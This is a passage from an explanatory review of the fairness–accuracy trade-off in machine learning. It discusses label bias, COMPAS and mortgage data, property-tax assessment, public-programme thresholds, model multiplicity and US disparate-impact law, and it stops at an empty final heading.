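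| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| PhD | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Mislabelling that affects each sex at random, whatever a person's degree, can't explain the whole gap between the share of men and the share of women with positive labels. If some deserving men had lost their positive labels, some men with PhDs would have negative ones, and none do. By the same reasoning, no undeserving man gained a positive label, so the men's true base rate is 71 percent. Two thirds of women with PhDs have positive labels, so at least two thirds of all deserving women must have kept theirs. The women's true base rate is then at most 27 percent divided by two thirds, or 41 percent, which is still below the men's.

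The same data also fit perfectly with the assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to deserve a positive label. At every degree level, the share of women with positive labels is two thirds of the men's share, as it would be if a third of deserving women had been wrongly given negative labels. Under this assumption, the gap that remains after correcting those labels exists because fewer of the women have advanced degrees. Someone who accepts this account would treat men and women with the same degree alike and wouldn't impose demographic parity.

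The test requires exact probabilities for every kind of person. Favier and colleagues also acknowledge that real mislabelling may well depend on people's features. The test can rule out an explanation under stated assumptions, but an explanation that passes could still be false.

### Pupils with two sets of labels

The strongest evidence about real people comes from the records of 856 school pupils, which include facts such as sex, study time and weekly alcohol consumption, and whether the pupil passed. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions*, showed participants some of these facts and asked them to predict who would pass. They also primed the participants, which biased the predictions against boys. Each pupil therefore has two labels, a biased guess and the actual result.

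Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks on the guesses, with and without fairness interventions, treating sex and parents' education as protected attributes. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They found the usual trade-off when they tested the models on guesses, but accuracy rose as fairness increased when they tested the same models on actual results.

The ranking of the interventions changed too. Those with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, probably because a model that matches the guesses more closely also copies more of the participants' mistakes. A developer who had only the guesses would probably have chosen the wrong method.

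The actual results are far more trustworthy than the guesses, though Defrance and colleagues expect that some bias remains in the results. The bigger limitation is that Lenders and Calders induced the bias in the guesses, so the experiment shows what happens when people's judgments are known to be unfair, but not how unfair the labels in ordinary datasets are.

The high pass rate also makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret. Only 149 pupils failed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 83 percent of the time. If the participants expected too many boys to fail, an intervention could raise accuracy just by making the model predict more passes for boys, even if the model got no better at identifying which boys would pass.

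*ProbLog4Fairness* uses the same pupils to test an approach in which a developer writes down how the labels went wrong and trains the model to allow for it. This approach had a higher F1 score than two standard fairness methods and a model that ignored sex when scored against the actual results, but the standard methods looked better when scored against the guesses. None of these models matched one trained on the actual results.

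The approach requires an estimate of how often labels are wrong, which a developer can get from a small sample with both kinds of label. In artificial data with a 30 percent chance of label bias, small errors in the estimate did little harm. The data on pupils were harder to work with because so few pupils had failed. Simpler versions of the model, which assumed that some kinds of mistake never happen, had higher F1 scores than the full version.

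Another experiment in *ProbLog4Fairness* used artificial groups whose true base rates differed. The standard methods removed the whole gap in predictions, including the part that reflected a real difference. Accounting for the known label errors removed only the part of the gap that those errors had caused.

### Faults in image labels

Image datasets contain naturally occurring label errors. In the CelebA photographs of celebrities, annotators often disagreed about whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and another research team later corrected those labels. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, a model trained on the corrected labels had an F1 score 10 percent higher on corrected test labels than a model trained on the original labels.

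The errors were more common in some kinds of photograph, such as blurry ones and those of smiling people. Training on the original labels while allowing for this pattern recovered part of the improvement. Allowing for three such attributes at once worked much better than allowing for any one of them. Mislabeling an open mouth is unlikely to lead to discrimination, but the same kind of error could matter if annotators were less careful with one group's faces.

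*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* studies models that mark which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour or a patch of damaged skin. Annotators may draw outlines too tightly or too loosely for one group, for instance when a mole stands out less against the skin. A model trained on these outlines learns to make the same error, and if the test outlines share it, the model can score well for that group while drawing the wrong boundary. The usual test score also doesn't show whether an outline is too tight or too loose, because it reduces the overlap between two outlines to a single number.

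The paper proposes a way to look for such faults without correct outlines. A developer trains models on part of the data, applies them to the rest, and counts the pixels where a confident prediction disagrees with the annotator. Comparing these counts between groups shows where disagreement is concentrated and whether the annotators tended to outline too much or too little.

To reduce the bias, the developer picks the group with the more reliable outlines, and the model then draws everyone's outlines in that group's style. The test datasets include 30,000 faces, with artificially shrunken outlines for some or all of the women, and 2,394 skin images with two to five annotations each.

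The paper acknowledges that confident disagreement can come from a fault in the model as easily as from a fault in the label, which weakens this check. The correction also depends on choosing the right group. An automatic version chooses the group that the model learns more easily at first, but that group may simply have easier images.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Records can also be accurate but describe the wrong thing. An American health care algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their health, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) found that this made Black patients look healthier than they were.

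Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care costs $10,000 a year for the white patient and $8,000 for the Black patient. A programme that offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 will help only the white patient. More data or better features wouldn't change this, because the cost predictions are already right. If the programme helped both patients, it would become less accurate at identifying people whose care costs more than $9,000 and better at identifying people who are ill.

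Unlike in the experiments with pupils and artificial data, the bias here arose in a real system. The researchers could detect it because they had data on patients' health that was separate from the data on spending. They did not need a fairness criterion to find it, and the most direct solution is to predict health instead of spending.

### Arrests and mortgage approvals

Criminal justice has no such separate measure, because nobody records the crimes that police never hear about. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that a fairer risk model need not make the public less safe, because the accuracy it appears to lose is accuracy in predicting arrests. The supporting data, on COMPAS and on mortgages, contain three different outcomes, none of which is a better label.

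| Data and fairness criterion | Outcome that counts as correct | Accuracy for Black people | Accuracy for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | COMPAS's own risk rating | 76.0% to 52.5% | 81.9% to 78.2% |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | COMPAS's own risk rating | 73.8% to 69.2% | 80.4% to 81.7% |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | Recorded reoffence within two years | 72.6% to 59.4% | 75.8% to 72.4% |
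| COMPAS, equalized odds | Recorded reoffence within two years | 74.6% to 74.2% | 78.5% to 77.5% |
| Mortgages, similar approval rates | Lender's past decision | Down almost 15 points | Down almost 2 points |

The first two rows apparently measure how well a model predicts COMPAS scores, since the paper's appendix gives the COMPAS score as the outcome. A loss of accuracy in those rows therefore doesn't show that the model is worse at predicting crime. The accuracy figures in the next two rows are calculated from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect predictions for 1,244 people.

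Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that ordinary models amplify bias. COMPAS rated Black people high risk 2.07 times as often as others, and a model trained on its ratings did so 2.66 times as often. Such amplification can happen whenever a model turns probabilities into decisions. If COMPAS rates 60 percent of people with certain features high risk, the model that imitates it most accurately will rate all of them high risk. The comparison shows that imitating COMPAS widens the gap between groups, but it doesn't show how much COMPAS itself amplified any bias in arrests.

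The model that satisfied demographic parity did so by rating almost nobody as high risk. It flagged 23 people, down from 300. It flagged 87 fewer people who had no recorded reoffence, but missed 190 more who had one. Among people who weren't Black, it flagged 4 percent of those with a recorded reoffence, down from 31 percent. Racial bias in arrests can't justify that drop, because it gives no reason to think that arrests overstate crime in this group.

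The result for equalized odds is more favourable. The model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more, so overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But it flagged about half as many people as before. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates for Broward County kept the number of detainees fixed, so unlike these results, they separate the effect of fairness from that of leniency.

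The mortgage figures come from an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023), who used American applications from 2019. A fairness intervention narrowed the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by about 6 percent for others. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, and the false positive rate rose by 362 percent.

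The "false positives" in that increase are people the model approved but a lender had refused. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write as if the model looked for people similar to those who had repaid, but it learned from approvals and refusals. Nobody knows how many of the extra borrowers would have defaulted, so we can't tell from the data whether making the model fairer would have cost lenders money or corrected unfair refusals.

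The argument about COMPAS therefore depends on other evidence that arrests are biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up about 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. A meta-analysis they cite found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They argue that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than this bias. They accept that a constraint could overcorrect, and they don't measure how large the correction should be.

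People who defend risk scores often accept that arrest data are biased. Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute the higher scores of Black defendants partly to longer arrest records, which predict reoffending. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) studied another risk assessment, used in federal probation. They attributed 66 percent of the racial difference in scores to criminal history, which they did not regard as a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that criminal history also reflects past policing.

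The two sides disagree most about violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that found no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after controlling for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. That is evidence against race as a cause of crime, but a court's risk model predicts what people will do in their actual circumstances. If poverty raises the rate of violence and is more common in one group, true base rates can differ even if race has no effect of its own.

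The case that arrest labels are biased is strongest for drug offences, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that models shouldn't use drug arrests to predict reoffending at all. Their objection applies less clearly to the Broward County estimates, which counted only arrests for violent crime.

### Choosing features when the labels are biased

A developer who can't get better labels may still be able to choose better features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that an extra feature can improve predictions of a biased label while worsening predictions of the true one. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that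 uses location as a feature will predict arrests better and may predict crime worse.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by random amounts, whose average they varied from 0 to 2.5 points.

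They first used a language model to turn each application into an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers, which is a common way to prepare text for a model. They left out gender as a feature, but another model could still identify it from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues from the applications lowered the AUC only to 0.81.

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues rewrote each application to look as if it came from a man or from a woman, and compared the predicted scores. In theory, the average advantage of the male version is

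−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The factor of 2 appears because the labels favour men and penalise women by the same amount. The 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the embedding, that an applicant is male. With b = 2.5, looking male is worth about 3.9 points. The measured bias closely matched the formula. At that level of bias, the model ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants, and the average true score of that top fifth was much lower.

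The first term shows that the model favoured women by 0.67 points even when the scores were unaltered. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant quality more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute for it. When they cancelled the model's response to gender by averaging its predictions for the male and female versions, it selected fewer women and a weaker class than their preferred method did.

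That method starts with a list of 396 things that admissions staff consider relevant, such as the grade in a particular course or the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored every application on each item, and a simple statistical model used those scores to predict the biased labels. Its predictions showed almost no bias at any value of b. Of the methods tested, this method selected the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring class.

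The model that used only the list predicted the true scores more accurately than the models that used embeddings, with or without the list. It predicted the biased scores less accurately, so a developer who tested the models only on the biased labels would have rejected it.

The experiment favours the list in two ways. The added bias depended only on gender, which the list leaves out. The "true" scores came from officers who judge applications on nearly the same criteria as the list, so the test can't show which applicants would have done best in the programme. Isley and colleagues also warn that biased labels can still distort the weight a model gives to legitimate criteria. If women do more public service, for example, a model trained on labels biased against women may give it too little weight.

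## Models that can be improved on both counts

A frontier forces a choice only on people whose models have already reached it. In the loan example with four risk levels, the frontier for demographic parity ran from 85 percent accuracy with a 25-point gap in approval rates to 80 percent with no gap. Suppose three lenders serve this population:

| | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
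| Lender 1 | 76% | 20 points |
| Lender 2 | 84% | 20 points |
| Lender 3 | 82% | 10 points |

Lenders 2 and 3 are on the frontier, so lender 2 can halve its gap only by giving up 2 points of accuracy. Lender 1 is well below the frontier and could halve its gap and gain 6 points of accuracy by copying lender 3. The frontier still affects lender 1's choice, because copying lender 2 would gain it 8 points but leave its gap unchanged.

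### Property tax

Smith and colleagues looked for room for this kind of improvement in American property tax, using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between a home's assessed value and its sale price. Without exemptions, an owner whose home is assessed 10 percent too high pays 10 percent more tax than they should under the law.

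Fairness here means that owners of cheap homes don't pay a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive ones. A tax that fails this test is regressive. One of the study's three measures, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessment to price divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. Suppose a county has two homes, one assessed at $120,000 that sold for $100,000 and one assessed at $450,000 that sold for $500,000. Their ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. The ratio of the totals is $570,000 to $600,000, or 0.95. Dividing 1.05 by 0.95 gives a differential of about 1.11, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

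By another measure, 98 percent of counties had regressive assessments. Corruption and legal caps explain some of this, but the main causes are poor data and crude models. An assessor who hasn't seen inside a house tends to guess too close to the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

Smith and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they compared a simple model that used three property features with a model that used up to 12 more. In the other, they started from the assessors' actual valuations and added Census data about each neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment, but not race. They left out states that cap increases in assessments.

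| | More property features | Census data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Both accuracy and fairness changed significantly | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other got worse | 1 | 9 |

The near-perfect agreement applies only to counties where both measures changed significantly. Census data improved both measures in about 14 percent of the counties tested. Still, that is more than 200 counties that could adopt the reform at little cost, since the data are free. On average, using the data would also lower assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30 percent of residents are Black.

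### When accuracy and fairness would conflict in property tax

Smith and colleagues give a formula for one pair of measures. For fairness, they fit a line relating the logarithm of the assessment ratio to the logarithm of the sale price. A downward slope means the tax is regressive. The slope depends on the covariance between predicted and actual log prices, and moving from model A to model B changes this covariance by

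½ × [(Var_B − Var_A) + (Bias_B² − Bias_A²) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)]

Var is the variance of a model's predictions, Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the average price, and MSE is the mean squared error, all in logarithms. The paper prints the bias term with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake. The sign doesn't matter in the case the paper discusses, because both models have the same bias.

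In that case, a more accurate model is less fair only if the variance of its predictions falls by more than its squared error does. If the squared error falls by 0.02 and the variance by 0.03, the formula gives −0.005, and the tax becomes more regressive. This can happen when a model reduces its errors by moving every prediction towards the average.

Better information usually has the opposite effect, because it helps a model distinguish cheap homes from expensive ones. If a model always predicts the true average log price of homes with the same features, any fall in its squared error comes with an equal rise in the variance of its predictions, so fairness on this measure must improve along with accuracy. Much of the agreement between the two goals therefore follows from this definition of fairness, although the study found similar results with its other measures.

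The property-tax models predict prices instead of sorting people into classes. A perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair, whereas a perfectly accurate classifier violates demographic parity when base rates differ. The property-tax results are good evidence that assessors can improve both accuracy and fairness, but little evidence that lenders who want equal approval rates can do the same.

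Even in property tax, some corrections make assessments more accurate but less fair. Owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County, Illinois, appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. Successful appeals mostly correct overvaluations of expensive homes and leave other errors uncorrected.

Sale prices may also be biased labels. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods are valued as much as 23 percent below comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that matching assessments to sale prices would still help owners there, who are now taxed as if their homes were worth more than buyers will pay.

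### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Many public agencies use models to decide who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers raise money for their classrooms.

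| Setting | Outcome to predict | Places | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | Race |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 500 properties | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils in El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 pupils | Over-age for their grade, or not |
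| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 projects | School poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that went on to have the outcome. For fairness they used equal opportunity.

Their adjustment gives each group its own threshold. Using a past cohort, they worked out how to divide the same total number of places among the groups so that true positive rates would be equal. They then gave each group's places to its highest-scoring members in a later cohort.

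Without the adjustment, the true positive rate in the Kansas programme was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250 percent. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, which in Kansas means fewer than five people out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

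When the number of places is fixed, equalising true positive rates between groups can cause only a small loss of precision, because the agency swaps one likely case for another. Each swap lowers the expected number of correct selections only by the difference between the two people's probabilities of being booked into jail. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups will be booked, and a list of 500 includes 180 of them from group A and 120 from group B. Precision is 60 percent, and group A's true positive rate is 50 percent higher than group B's. If people near the cut-off have a 0.60 probability of being booked in group A and 0.55 in group B, moving about 52 places to group B equalises the rates. The list is then expected to have two or three fewer correct selections, and precision falls to about 59.5 percent.

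Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it directly. They expect the adjustment to reduce precision more on longer lists, because an agency would have to go further down the ranking, where likely cases are rarer, to equalise the rates. But in Kansas, the adjustment made almost no difference to precision at any list length they tried. They also expect a larger loss where the features predict much less well for one group.

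A fixed number of places doesn't guarantee a small loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also held the number of detainees fixed in Broward County, and estimated that requiring equal false positive rates would raise violent crime by 7 percent. The court in their study detained 30 percent of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador had places for about 3 percent of pupils. The studies also used different criteria and measures of loss, so the share selected may not fully explain the difference in their results.

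In an initial test on the Kansas data, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so picking the fairest one wouldn't have solved the county's problem. In *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, Aupperlee (2021) quotes Ghani as saying that "off-the-shelf systems won't work".

### Adjusting the most accurate model

Setting a separate threshold for each group is one of the simplest fairness interventions, and researchers have published hundreds of papers that claim to improve on it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually set the thresholds for exact equality while letting other methods leave a gap between groups, which made thresholds look less accurate by comparison. They also built the methods on different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model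 was better.

Cruz and Hardt solved the second problem by "unprocessing" each fair model, which means choosing new thresholds for each group to make the model as accurate as possible. Suppose a fair model is 80 percent accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 82 percent accurate with a gap of 20. Neither is clearly better. But if unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 81 percent, the ordinary model probably has better scores. Thresholds that reduce the ordinary model's gap to 5 points should then leave it at least as accurate as the fair model.

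They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys, and measured fairness by equalized odds. In each test, they unprocessed every model and picked the most accurate one without considering fairness. They then calculated its best thresholds for a range of tolerated gaps. At every level of fairness, this model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

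In three of the five main census tasks, the model Cruz and Hardt picked had originally been trained with a fairness method, so the method had produced better scores as well as fairer decisions. They suggest that extra computing may be one reason, since some fairness methods take about ten times as long to train.

Adjusting the thresholds still lowers accuracy as the tolerance gets stricter, so the trade-off remains. But to estimate the accuracy loss that fairness itself requires, researchers need to start with the most accurate model they can build. Otherwise the reported trade-off partly reflects a poor model or method.

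The results apply to equalized odds and tabular data. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that group thresholds are close to the best possible when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, and scores are more likely to be that accurate for census tables than for images or text. The method also requires the decision-maker to use each person's group membership, which American lenders are not allowed to do.

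### Equally accurate models with different disparities

A lender that can't use group membership in its decisions can still train many models and choose a fairer one. Many models can be equally accurate but make different decisions, which researchers call "model multiplicity".

Suppose two models make the same decisions about group A in the loan population, approving 500 people, and each makes 200 mistakes about group B. The first model refuses 150 of the 300 repayers in group B and approves 50 defaulters, so it approves 200 people in that group. The second refuses 100 repayers and approves 100 defaulters, so it approves 300. The two models are equally accurate, but the gap in approval rates between the groups is 30 points with the first and 20 with the second.

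Such differences can arise by chance, for instance from the random sample of training data. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) measured these differences on three datasets: Adult, newer census data on employment, and mortgage applications from New York. For each dataset and each of three kinds of model, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample.

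Across models, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5 percent.

A spread of nearly 5 points in accuracy is not trivial, since conventional interventions in Li and colleagues' benchmark lost 1.5 points or less on average. Hays and colleagues warn that lenders often train on hundreds of thousands of cases or more, which would probably make their models more alike and leave less to gain from searching among them.

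Searching is cheap at this scale, at about $0.00004 per model. To help a firm decide when to stop, Hays and colleagues calculated a limit on how much the next model can be expected to reduce the gap:

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest gap so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best so far. The improvement can't be larger than u, because the gap can't go below zero. After 101 models with a best gap of 10 points and a risk of 5 percent, the limit is about 0.7 points. This is cautious, since actual gains in the experiments fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models.

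In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different kinds of model rather than only tuning one, and they consider the extra work small.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

These searches matter in the United States because, under the doctrine of disparate impact, a firm can be liable for a policy that applies the same rules to everyone but harms one group more. A rejected loan applicant would first show that approval rates differ between groups. The lender can reply that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is a policy that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

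*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of model multiplicity, a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists. A lender that stopped at its first accurate model might then be liable for a disparity it could have avoided. The law is unclear about how much more an alternative may cost. The federal housing department objected to "materially greater costs" in 2020, but said in 2023 that some added cost wouldn't rule an alternative out.

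Federal agencies have since retreated from the doctrine. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, in line with other agencies, according to Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* announced a lawsuit against those changes by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association on 29 October. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

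### Limits on the search

Even where the doctrine applies, it is difficult to prove that a better alternative exists. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that a plaintiff can nearly always find a model that looks better on existing data. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people recorded as repaying in the lender's old data, plus every applicant since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. Testing the rule on held-back data would show that it doesn't work, but none are left by the time of a lawsuit. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

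*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. This requirement excludes models that narrow the gap by making more mistakes about one group.

Lenders might argue that unequal base rates make a disparity unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues answer with a theorem. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ here is the weight the firm gives to false positives. If group A has the higher base rate, decisions with no disparity and at least the same utility exist whenever the model's utility is no higher than

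1 − min(n_A/n₊, λ × n_B/n₋) × (b_A − b_B)

where n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and b_A and b_B are the base rates. In the loan population, with λ = 1, this limit is 0.83. The most accurate rule for the four risk levels has a utility of only 0.68, so the theorem implies that equally useful decisions with no disparity exist.

But a lender with those features couldn't find them, because demographic parity lowers both accuracy and utility when the lender knows only the four risk levels. The theorem allows any set of decisions, including ones that require knowing who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to make these decisions. Their result shows that base rates alone don't rule out an alternative, but a plaintiff still has to find one.

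They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is a weak excuse for a lender, because a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the best model, though it has no such guarantee if it has only a sample.

Laufer and colleagues then tested a simple search. They trained 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measured the result on another. On Adult, this reduced the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 points compared with the average version. Utility rose slightly for random forests and fell slightly for logistic regression. On the small German Credit dataset, which already had little disparity, the search made no significant difference.

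These gains are much smaller than the 20-point range that Hays and colleagues found, partly because that range runs from the worst model to the best. A firm also has to choose a model using limited data. On Adult, the chosen version had the smallest disparity on new data only 30 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the kind of model and search. Laufer and colleagues therefore caution against penalising firms for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, since this will often happen even when a firm searches honestly.

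## Is the trade-off inherent or an artefact

Researchers can accept every theorem about the trade-off and still disagree about whether it is inherent. Some regard it as a fact about the population, some blame flawed data, and some think the question is badly framed.

### A fact about the population

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the trade-off exists regardless of how it is described. They take fairness to mean similar outcomes for different groups. If the groups differ in the population, a good model trained on a representative sample will reproduce the difference, so making outcomes more similar adds errors. Fairness and accuracy are compatible only where the groups are already alike, in which case no fairness intervention is needed.

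They want researchers to be "more straightforward about what is being sacrificed in the name of equity", but they don't conclude that outcomes should stay unequal. They also dislike calling any difference between groups "bias", because in statistics the word means a departure from the true value. Someone who uses it in both senses can end up calling a true value biased.

Zhao and Gordon's theorem strongly supports this view for demographic parity, but Poe and El Mestari go too far in applying the view to every fairness measure and to any data with group differences. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, and demographic parity does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate rule already approves the same share of each group. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, note that studies finding no trade-off often use equalized odds or calibration.

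For criteria of that kind, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, see accuracy and fairness as complements. They consider models whose scores match actual frequencies in the population as a whole. For such a model, a weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and the imbalance of its errors between groups always equals

mean squared error × difference in group prevalence between outcomes

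In the loan population, group A makes up 62.5 percent of recorded repayers and 41.7 percent of recorded defaulters. The second factor is therefore about 0.21 for every model, so a lender that halves its squared error also halves the total unfairness. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many interventions mainly replaced one kind of unfairness with another, and those that lowered accuracy tended to increase the total. The total does not include demographic parity, so a lender that wants equal approval rates can't rely on the result.

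Poe and El Mestari's own experiment doesn't establish whether the trade-off is inherent. They measured how much standard interventions changed three artificial datasets, but didn't report any classifier's accuracy. In one dataset, both groups had a base rate of 50 percent, so by their argument fairness and accuracy should not conflict, yet that dataset had the largest group difference on their measure.

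### A product of flawed data

Dutta and colleagues agree that there is a trade-off on the recorded data, but they don't think researchers should measure accuracy on those data. They propose measuring it on "ideal" data instead, which represent everyone without bias. Their Theorem 2 shows that data with the right properties are always mathematically possible.

The theorem concerns cases where the features separate positives from negatives less well in one group than in the other, as the exam did for group 0. Lowering that group's cut-off from 2.5 to 2 satisfied equal opportunity but caused more errors. According to the theorem, group 0 could have had scores that separate its positives from its negatives as well as group 1's scores do, and for which 2 is the most accurate cut-off, so the fair rule would lose no accuracy.

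To construct such scores, Dutta and colleagues blend the recorded distributions of negatives, P₀, and positives, P₁:

ideal P₀(x) = P₀(x)^(1−w) × P₁(x)^w / Z_w

ideal P₁(x) = P₀(x)^(1−v) × P₁(x)^v / Z_v

Z_w and Z_v make each distribution add up to 1. With w = 0 and v = 1, nothing changes. Dividing the second formula by the first and taking logarithms gives

log(ideal P₁ / ideal P₀) = (v − w) × log(P₁ / P₀) + log(Z_w / Z_v)

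The best rule for the recorded data ranks people by the ratio on the right. As long as v is larger than w, the best rule for the ideal data ranks them in the same order and differs only in its cut-off. Dutta and colleagues set v = 1, which leaves the positives unchanged, and choose w so that the best cut-off is the fair one.

In the exam example, w is −1/3. This lowers the average score of unqualified people in group 0 from 1 to 0 and makes the group's scores identical to group 1's. A cut-off of 2 now misclassifies only 2.3 percent of group 0.

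### Whether the ideal data describe anyone

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that other ideal distributions may exist. For instance, scores in group 0 could average 1 for unqualified people and 3 for qualified people, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cut-off of 2 would again be the most accurate, with the same error rate of 2.3 percent. The real exam is too generous to unqualified people compared with the first set of ideal scores, but too generous to qualified people and too noisy for everyone compared with the second. Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the distributions closest to the recorded ones, but those aren't necessarily the true ones.

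The same formulas can make an unfair rule the most accurate one. With w = 1/3, unqualified people in group 0 average 2 and qualified people average 4, so the best cut-off is 3. On the recorded scores, that cut-off rejects 15.9 percent of the group's qualified members, compared with 2.3 percent in group 1. Dutta and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that qualified and unqualified people are in truth equally separable in both groups. They assume that the better-measured group's features are as informative as the truth, and would revise this if new features separated that group even better. The assumption may be reasonable for an exam, but the theorem does not prove it.

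The theorem also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. The accuracy on ideal data is the accuracy the same cut-off would have with a better exam. Until someone improves the exam, the fairer rule serves the employer's purpose less well.

Cooper and Abrams find it contradictory to call the observed data biased while treating the labels as correct. It would be if the labels were biased, but an exam can be noisy even when an employer knows exactly who did the job well. Poe and El Mestari object that Dutta and colleagues mistake real group differences for inaccuracies. Their objection doesn't apply to the exam example, where half of each group is qualified.

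Even clean data would not guarantee fairness. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, for any learning method, there are problems where the data contain no errors and a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists, yet the expected disparity between groups is at least 1/4. This happens because the number of examples is limited, so several rules can fit the same sample equally well but treat a group very differently. The result describes a worst case and applies to the models people build, not to the best possible one.

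### A badly framed question

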